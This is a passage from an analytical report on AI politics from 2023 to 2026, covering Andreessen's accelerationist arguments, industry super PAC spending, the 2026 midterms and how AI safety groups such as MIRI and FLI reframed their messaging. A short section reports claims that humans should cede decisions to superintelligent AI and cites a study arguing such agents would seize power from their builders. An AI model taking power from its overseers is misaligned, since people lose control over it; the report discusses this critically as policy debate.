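Andreessen made the China argument four months before the manifesto, in a June 2023 essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes its claim that "the single greatest risk of AI" is China winning, and Fortune (2023) reports its closing line on the subject, "We win, they lose". The manifesto never mentions China and has only a few sentences on autocratic rivals. Andreessen therefore already had both arguments in 2023, and the one about China proved more useful in Washington.

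Andreessen explained why on Joe Rogan's podcast that July. According to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, he found he could have two quite different conversations with the "exact same person". The official disliked technology companies and wanted to damage them, but wanted American companies to win once China came up.

Lobbyists rarely describe the effect of a frame so openly. Still, this account is an anecdote from someone with a large financial interest, and officials who say encouraging things in a meeting may vote otherwise. Andreessen also seems to believe what he says about China, so the account isn't evidence of insincerity.

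The frame shifts the debate from whether to restrain AI companies to whose companies should win. But like energy security in the climate debate, it can lead the audience to a different policy from the one its advocates want. An official who fears China may want to restrict chip exports, or to stop American companies from publishing models that anyone can download. In his June essay, Andreessen asked for the opposite policy on publishing models. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* lists barrier-free, open-source AI among his proposals.

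In the same essay, Andreessen made the argument about small firms, warning that large AI companies might use exaggerated risks to get rules that kept competitors out. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz expanded this into "The Little Tech Agenda", which presented start-ups as the main victims of bad regulation. Many politicians in both parties distrust the largest technology companies, so appeals on behalf of start-ups get more sympathy. This message became harder to maintain a year later, when Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and the president of OpenAI funded the same political network.

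The manifesto also promised that job growth "can continue forever". The jobs argument may be the weakest of the newer ones, because the heads of several AI companies have predicted that their products will replace a great many workers.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote a milder reply to Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) reported that his essay, "My techno-optimism", was 10,000 words long. Buterin agreed that most technology makes people better off and that delaying it can be terrible, but he thought advanced AI was unusually likely to be an exception.

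Buterin called his position d/acc. Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies selectively, favouring those that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software. He complained that accelerationists and their opponents both had too many plans for giving a small group "extreme and opaque power".

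People on both sides found the essay reasonable, but d/acc is only moderate in some respects. In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin said that if holding companies liable for harm proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Most AI safety policy institutes have never asked for anything so drastic. D/acc also does little for the large AI companies, since its supporters object to the concentration of power those companies represent.

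### Did the aims change?

The reasons for going faster have changed much more than the requests to government.

| Date | Source | Main reasons | What government should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Jezos and bayeslord | The universe favours growing intelligence | Avoid over-regulating and let markets adapt |
| June 2023 | Andreessen's essay | AI's benefits and the danger of China winning | Let companies build freely, protect no cartel, leave open-source AI alone |
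| October 2023 | Andreessen's manifesto | Growth and saved lives | Abandon the precautionary principle |
| Since August 2025 | Leading the Future | A stronger, more prosperous country | Pass one light national rulebook that overrides state laws |

The demand for federal override is new, but so is the state regulation it would block, so someone who wanted companies left alone in 2023 would naturally have wanted override by 2025. In 2023 the states had hardly any laws on advanced AI. California's legislature passed the first major bill on the most powerful systems in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 that July, and Leading the Future launched the next month.

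The network wants light federal rules, although "a national framework" sounds like a request for regulation and could also describe a strict federal law. If the network accepted demanding federal duties in return for overriding state laws, that would be better evidence that its aim had changed than any new slogan.

Andreessen has changed his emphasis but kept his aim, and his spending is consistent with this. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that he and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million. On 1 January 2026, his firm reissued a 2023 podcast episode about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). The episode's summary mentions growth and abundance but not murder or enemies. This is weak evidence of what he tells his own supporters, because reposting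 an old episode takes little conviction, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

OpenAI's leaders may have changed their position, not just their wording. In 2023 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. Two years later its president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to a network that wants light rules, which are a different policy from licensing. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation isn't proof of company policy.

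### What Leading the Future advertised

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It has one arm for each party and launched with more than $100 million. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes its promise to "support candidates aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose the rest. NOTUS reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

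Voters could easily have missed all this. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, told Utah voters they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan mentions AI, although the donors cared how each man would vote on it and presumably had no settled view on MAGA.

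The network seems to have kept AI mostly out of its appeals for votes, though two ads are too few to show how often it raised the subject. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, did advertise on AI, with a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that began in late 2025. The network probably avoided the topic with voters because AI was both unpopular and a low priority. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites a March poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues.

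This goes further than the climate and marriage campaigns. Advertisements about green jobs still promoted a climate policy, and viewers knew what they were being asked to support. An advertisement about MAGA doesn't reveal the policy its donors want.

### The Bores race

The network's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, even though one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded the company.

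Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, supported Bores. It has significant backing from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, but Anthropic donated to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Stan puts Public First's spending on Bores at about $15 million, while Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the committees that favour AI safety.

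Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, told both AI camps that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is really meant to influence other politicians, who learn that they may become targets if they write AI laws without the industry. If he is right, the result in one district matters less than the bills that legislators are too afraid to introduce, which are nearly impossible to count. But legislators needn't conclude that AI money beat Bores, because Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

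### The 2026 results

In March, the candidates the network backed won all three of the Republican House primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported, and it planned to spend $125 million on the midterms. But in a House primary in Illinois, the network's Think Big group put more than $1 million behind Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost to Donna Miller, Fortune (2026) reported. By late June the network had backed or opposed candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

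After the primaries, AI super PACs largely withdrew from close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how much the public disliked AI. Safe seats also appeal to lobbies because a donation to a certain winner buys goodwill at no risk.

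The main exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, less than Leading the Future alone had planned to spend. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

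These results don't prove that the money backfired. Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans with no AI money lost too, as did most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' victory to anger over data centres. Earlier wins are equally hard to interpret because the committees mostly backed incumbents, who usually win.

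Opponents were much more willing to talk about AI than the industry's own advertisers. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats and their allies advertised on AI or the power of technology companies. One ad, in North Carolina, attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. The count doesn't prove Tech Oversight's claim that the message wins elections, and the group has an interest in making that claim because it campaigns against these companies and wants Democrats to keep attacking them. The Buckhout ad does show a risk of avoiding AI in the industry's ads, since opponents can turn attention to who sponsored them.

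### Data centres and "Super Intelligence"

Data centres gave opponents of AI a local issue to vote on, and in November voters opposed the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In August, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm had already told AI companies, in a memo about Ohio, that a party could not repair "the toxic brand of an entire segment of the economy" and that the companies had to do it themselves (Wilkins, 2026, *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash Against AI*).

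In *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), the conservative columnist Deroy Murdock accused the industry of staying silent. That is a little unfair, because Meta had run television ads about the jobs at its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, and in January Microsoft had made promises to the communities around its data centres. It said it would pay enough for electricity to keep them from raising other customers' bills, and would stop asking for local property tax breaks. Microsoft's approach seems more promising, because data centres employ few people once they are built, and because residents can check a promise about their bills. It is also a concession, since it changes what the company will do as well as what it says.

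Meanwhile, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November, in *What's In A Name?*, that the legal definition had not changed, so the new name covers the same software. On the day of the order, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

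Using "superintelligence" as the new name for AI could cause problems for ControlAI and Stop AI, which want to ban superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. If the word comes to include chatbots and spam filters, both groups will seem to want to ban those too, and will look more extreme even though their demands haven't changed. The name could also alarm people who were already uneasy about AI. Either effect would depend on the public adopting the term, which a government can require only its own staff to use.

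### Did e/acc help or hurt the companies?

Even without radical tactics, e/acc could have helped the companies by making their positions look moderate. Legislators who have read the claim that slowing AI is murder may find light national rules more reasonable. The centre of the debate has moved in the companies' favour since 2023, when Altman was recommending licences.

But other causes explain that shift at least as well, including a new president in 2025 and the political money. Contrast also requires an audience that knows both groups, and most legislators had probably never heard of Beff Jezos. The experiments give little reason to expect a large effect from radical demands alone, and in the Austrian one, moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Prominent people in the industry instead associated themselves with e/acc. Andreessen named its founders as patron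 saints, Tan adopted the label, and Altman joked to Jezos online that nobody could out-accelerate him.

There is better evidence that e/acc and the manifesto gave critics material. The day after the manifesto appeared, Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said that Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end of an essay that was mostly a defence of technology. 404 Media highlighted the line about murder. That December, a Business Insider headline, reproduced in Language Log's *Effective X*, said that e/acc "doesn't care if humans are replaced by AI" as long as its members make money. Jezos and bayeslord had already made it easy to accuse the movement of not caring whether AI replaced humans.

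Critics also came to treat e/acc and the industry as one. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White called e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes accelerationism as an ideology influencing AI development. It attributes to e/acc beliefs that are largely Andreessen's, such as that everything good comes from growth. This is assimilation, but these critics were unlikely to side with the companies anyway.

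The 2026 campaign suggests that the damage went no further. Tech Oversight found Democratic ads about living costs, political favours, children's safety, health insurance and the dangers of AI, but mentions none about the will of the universe or post-human intelligence. Opponents had more familiar material, much of it from the companies. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the public hated AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". On this evidence, e/acc had a small effect on the companies' standing, more likely bad than good.

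### Who wants to hand decisions to AI?

The idea of humans giving way to machines returned to the news on 25 November 2026, this time in connection with Anthropic, a company that favours more regulation. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The story also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

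Amodei's reply appeared in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

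Moderates usually look mild beside extremists on their own side. In this dispute, Altman and Wang had no such extremists, but they could look mild beside a competitor whom the press had just linked to an extreme view. The contrast is convenient for them because their own companies are also trying to build superintelligence.

The accusation doesn't distinguish between predicting that people will hand over power, believing that they should, and being willing to let software make particular decisions. Someone can make the prediction or let software make some decisions without believing that people should hand over power. Anthropic's support for stronger safeguards and its donation to an ally of Public First don't fit a plan to give up human control, though the reported views of some of its staff do suggest one. But employees of a large company disagree, and what some of them expect or hope for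 isn't necessarily the company's goal.

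## How have AI safety advocates changed their message?

After 2023, some AI safety advocates spoke more bluntly about extinction and asked for more drastic action, while others talked about children, jobs and national security. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the movement's largest organisations, did both. Advocates of faster AI also changed the arguments they made, but kept asking governments for much the same thing.

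### From a six-month pause to an open-ended ban

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Within days, FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the request was limited to a six-month pause, during which companies could go on selling existing products and doing most other research. None of the leading companies paused.

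That May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, was more direct about the danger. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice this fear and to show them how many others shared it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. Signing required little of them, because the statement doesn't specify any action to take.

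In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement that both warned of the danger and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. FLI counts more than 134,000 signatures. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no end date and no technical threshold. Without a threshold, the demand is less likely to become outdated. The 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", described almost nothing in March 2023 and now covers models that people run on their own computers. But the new statement also leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree.

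A year later, people who had not started out worrying about extinction were also demanding a halt. On 20 October 2026, activists rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses to "Freeze AI Now" until the public and Congress could set rules. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), the rallies were organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had launched in August. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Their demand was close to FLI's in 2023, but their signs were about water and the power of big technology companies.

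### MIRI gives up on diplomacy

Of the established organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its position the most and became the bluntest. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on making such AI safe. By 2023 its leaders thought nobody would finish that research in time, as its chief executive explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024).

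MIRI had also found the public more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down", meaning a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and to save its credibility. It declined because many other groups were already doing that, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, and because it thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them. Its most important reason was that legislators normally settle for compromises, and MIRI thinks a compromise on this question would still end in everyone's death. On that view, a politician who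 supports a halt for some milder reason will accept the first good compromise offered.

Someone who thinks the risk is 5%, or that modest rules would remove most of it, has much less reason to prefer bluntness. MIRI accepted that officials might stop inviting it to meetings for a while. Safety advocates disagree about whether other groups should be equally candid.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI (2025) reports endorsements from figures as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Reviewers tended either to admire the book or to dismiss it. Members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking, though they may have said so out of politeness.

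MIRI's blunt message evidently didn't put off wealthy donors, but it hadn't yet attracted many small ones. That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, aiming for $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant added $1.6 million. Only 195 of those donors were new, which is not many after a bestseller. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two large gifts that followed: $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

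### Security, children and jobs

Other people in the field moved towards concerns that politicians already had. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, the risk that worries safety advocates most, and that July it launched a £15 million fund for research on the problem. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025.

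A government chose the British name, so it isn't direct evidence of what campaigners think. But campaigners do court people in national security. Even MIRI looked for advisers with national security experience and advertised the book with praise from a retired general.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shifted its message toward the concerns of families and workers. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that started in five states, including Iowa and Kentucky. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) quotes an advertisement about "hands that carve, shape, teach and care", and a mother who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The announcement says that AI is erasing jobs and invading homes, but doesn't mention extinction.

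Some campaigners start with familiar concerns about AI to lead people towards the unfamiliar one, extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a drive to convince the public that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. The drive included an eight-week fellowship for online creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as automation at work. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay from inside the movement, argues for raising familiar concerns first and cites a trial by Social Change Lab.

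Advocates also have reasons to keep their distance from effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was one of its most prominent donors, was convicted of fraud in November 2023. The policy writer Anton Leicht says in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that Trump administration officials track which groups take money from the big AI safety funders and readily dismiss those groups. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term effective altruism and thought it a bit outdated, although several of the company's founders had long-standing ties to the movement.

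That November Open Philanthropy, the largest funder with roots in effective altruism, renamed itself Coefficient Giving. It said it wanted to work with more donors, so the new name is only weak evidence that it was embarrassed by those roots. Most of its money still comes from Moskovitz, who gave MIRI $10 million.

### Did the aims change?

MIRI chose a blunt message and FLI chose a familiar one for its advertising, so it is useful to compare their demands, their spending and what they tell supporters.

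| Organisation | Demands in 2023 | Demands by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, or at least the legal and technical means to impose one later | An international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, with monitoring of AI chips |
| FLI | A six-month pause, then audits, control of computing power, national agencies, liability for harm and labels for AI content | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it, off-switches, independent review, liability, labels, and protection for children |

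MIRI's demand has hardly changed, though MIRI has added detail through a draft agreement in 2025 and a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects signs that China would cooperate. Its spending has changed more in purpose than in amount. MIRI used to pay people to solve the technical problem and now pays them mainly to persuade governments to stop. It spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it expected to spend around $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance.

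MIRI tells its donors the same thing it tells everyone else, that the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI is lethal. It gives less prominence to its belief that never building such AI would be tragic, which appears in a footnote to its 2024 communications strategy. Bourgon reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to enhance human intelligence first and then return to the problem. This could surprise supporters who never want superintelligence to be built, but MIRI published both statements itself, so an opponent who quoted them would reveal very little.

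While FLI's advertisements became gentler, its demands grew from a short pause to a ban on superintelligence with no end date. *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists the seven recommendations in FLI's April 2023 policy brief, none of which was a ban on any kind of AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI promoted with a broad coalition in March 2026, contains 33 principles. One repeats the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would make executives criminally liable for some harms and require companies to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts.

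The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sharply increased its spending on persuasion. Its *Audited Financial Statements* show $960,938 for marketing and communication in 2023 and $1.9 million in 2024. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $5.8 million, about an eighth of all spending. The accounts show that FLI took public opinion more seriously, but not which message it paid for, because they don't separate advertisements about superintelligence from those about children.

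The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) funding offers one clue about goal drift. A single donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025, and $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI therefore has almost no donors who were attracted by its gentler message, and outsiders can't easily pull it towards working only on child safety. For the same reason, the public can't correct it by withholding money.

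The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) says that FLI sought to reduce "large-scale harm and existential risk". As of 2026, its website still promotes a study by its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, arguing that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them. By all three checks, FLI changed its public emphasis and kept its original aim. It may also have acquired new aims, since in March 2026 it agreed to help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions, work that would make little sense as a disguised attempt to stop superintelligence.

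### Data centres as common ground

Opposition to data centres is much larger than the AI safety movement. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, counted 142 local groups in 24 states and $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders soon did the same. New York legislators proposed a three-year halt. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In November voters opposed the centres in nearly every ballot measure.

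Safety groups have clear reasons to ally with residents who oppose local data centres. Companies need data centres to train larger models, so stopping one may slow the research a little. The residents are also numerous, know the area and have elected officials who respond to them.

But the two sides want different things. A resident who objects to higher electricity bills could be satisfied by a promise like Microsoft's to cover the full cost, and one who objects to water use could accept a different cooling system. In both cases the data centre opens and the training goes ahead. If the residents block the centre, the company may build in another state or abroad. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, though a company short of computing power could still give its research priority over its customers.

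AI safety advocates and broader anti-AI groups also disagree about facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who misunderstood the situation would overwhelm an alliance between the two, and gave water use as an example. Many in AI safety think campaigners exaggerate how much water AI uses, so a safety group that joins a protest about water must either repeat a claim it doubts or correct its allies in public.

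Few AI safety groups seem to have joined the opposition to data centres so far. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke at the San Francisco rally in October, where some signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". PauseAI had earlier marched in London with groups that had other worries about AI. MIRI and FLI have kept their focus on superintelligence and families, and neither has made data centres a central cause. Sanders may be the most important link between the two movements, because he has campaigned against data centres and also appeared in a viral video about the threat of superhuman AI.

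### Would a coalition capture the cause?

Leicht argued in September 2025 that safety advocates shouldn't try to build a popular movement. He pointed out that most people who favour regulating AI do so because they worry about jobs or the environment, or distrust technology companies. A movement large enough to matter would have to recruit them on those grounds, and they would bring their own priorities.

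Leicht thinks AI safety is unusually bad at holding such a coalition together. Movements rally around simple demands and treat changing them as betrayal, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement that had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would now be defending something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths fell, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. He therefore expects supporters to drift towards more popular causes, and politicians to offer them laws that satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" but do little for safety.

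Leicht also fears losing existing support. When the Senate refused to block state AI laws in July 2025, senators believed that public opposition was real. If AI safety funders had been organising that opposition, the industry could have called it artificial. Leicht prefers narrow groups with their own constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. He adds that policy groups suffer less guilt by association when their allies aren't recognisably AI safety groups, though an opponent could call this concealment.

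Social Change Lab is more hopeful about diversity. In the report *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found a small movement concentrated in rich countries and split between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction. They also estimated that funding for civic work on AI safety is less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The organisation's article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, says campaigners should connect the Hollywood writers' strike and wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition with warnings about existential risk.

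Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement held together despite many quarrels because its members agreed on one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. Some groups blocked roads, some bought shares in energy companies, and others ran candidates. She was less sure that people worried about AI could agree on a goal like that, and suggested that their groups start by meeting regularly.

Leicht's argument exposes a weakness in the comparison. Climate campaigners can check emissions every year, whatever their reasons for caring. A pause on training larger models would help someone who fears extinction and perhaps someone who fears losing her job, but it would do nothing for someone the police arrested because of software already in use. PauseAI solves this problem by accepting many reasons but making only one demand, which leaves out people harmed by existing software unless they also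 want a pause.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives both sides some evidence. More than 900 people and 313 organisations signed it with the ban on superintelligence intact, so a broad coalition hasn't captured FLI yet. But the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement. Its eight policies cover matters such as collective bargaining and copyright, but not superintelligence. The institute also asked people to recognise AI's limitations, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's warning. The unions have publicly supported FLI without adopting its main fear, and they could leave if a good labour law came along. Nine months is too short to tell whether they will.

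Leicht's worry about artificial support looks weaker after the 2026 elections. A senator can ignore many phone calls if a think tank paid for them, but can't as easily dismiss the voters in dozens of local ballots. But those voters were rejecting data centres, and Leicht would say that a politician can satisfy them without acting on superintelligence.

PauseAI US wants a large, nonpartisan coalition. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer that anyone may join for any reason, provided they accept the group's proposed solutions. He had worked in environmental policy and watched climate change become a partisan issue in America, and he said the group must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

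Bipartisanship was easier to promise in 2025 than it is now. FLI has persuaded people from both parties to sign the same statement, including Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Many Republicans have also joined local opposition to data centres. But Democrats campaigned against AI companies in 2026 and then won Congress, which gives them a reason to claim the issue and Republicans a reason to resist it. PauseAI US can choose its own words and meet members of both parties, but it can't control which party campaigns on AI.

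### Critics of the extinction frame

Other critics reject the choice between extinction and familiar concerns because they think talk of extinction itself helps AI companies. In their view, it makes the products sound immensely powerful, shifts attention from present harms to future ones, and leaves the companies as the experts governments must consult. The pause letter had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who replied within days that the harms from AI were already here and came from the companies that built and used it.

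The AI Now Institute studies the power of technology companies. Its co-director, Amba Kak, says in *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* that AI must matter to people as something that affects their material lives, not as "this abstract tech thing over there". FLI's advertisements about work and children seem to follow the same advice, though FLI came to it from the opposite side.

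In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) tried to measure how the language of safety has affected research. The study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook papers on ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

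The evidence that safety research grew is convincing, but the contrast on race is partly a result of the method. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would normally have counted as ethics. Safety's rising share also does not prove that it displaced other research, since the number of papers nearly tripled over the period. Silva's account of company policies is stronger evidence for the complaint. Most of the frameworks in which AI developers say when they would hold back a model cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for racial discrimination.

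Advocates have not addressed this criticism in their broader message of 2026. The 33 principles of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include protections for children, families, faith communities and free speech, but none mentions racial discrimination, and civil rights appear only in the unions' supplement. The British institute had dropped bias as a topic when it took up security. Advocates who looked for familiar concerns mostly chose ones that conservatives share.

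Whether extinction warnings serve AI companies depends on what the speaker asks for. MIRI was warning about AI years before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and it wants them to stop, so it is unlikely to be promoting them. The 2023 statement fits the critics' account better, because company leaders could sign it and continue their work. Even endorsing a ban can commit a company leader to little. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is one of the first names on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In November 2025 he set up a team there to build what he calls humanist superintelligence.

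## Which messages about AI risk move the public?

Many Americans think AI could be catastrophic, but few rank it among their main concerns. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In May and June 2026, The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters. About a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

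A message can therefore win agreement without raising the issue's salience or leading anyone to act. Campaigners need to know whether a test measured agreement, salience or action, because a legislator can safely ignore people who agree with a pollster but vote on other issues.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with harms close to people's lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last.

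This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. For example, if 100 people saw the same four messages, each message's score would be the number who chose it as most compelling minus the number who chose it as least compelling.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60 | 5 | +55 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Weapons | 7 | 25 | −18 |
| Extinction | 3 | 60 | −57 |

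The scores always add up to zero, so some message has to do badly even if all four are persuasive. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading a message. If 30% sign after reading about jobs and 20% after reading about extinction, the extinction message has doubled the number of signatures. If 12% sign after reading about jobs and 5% after reading about extinction, the extinction message has halved it. People could give the same survey answers in both cases. The method is good at ranking messages, since respondents can't call every message compelling, but it can't show that the lowest-ranked message fails to persuade people or puts them off.

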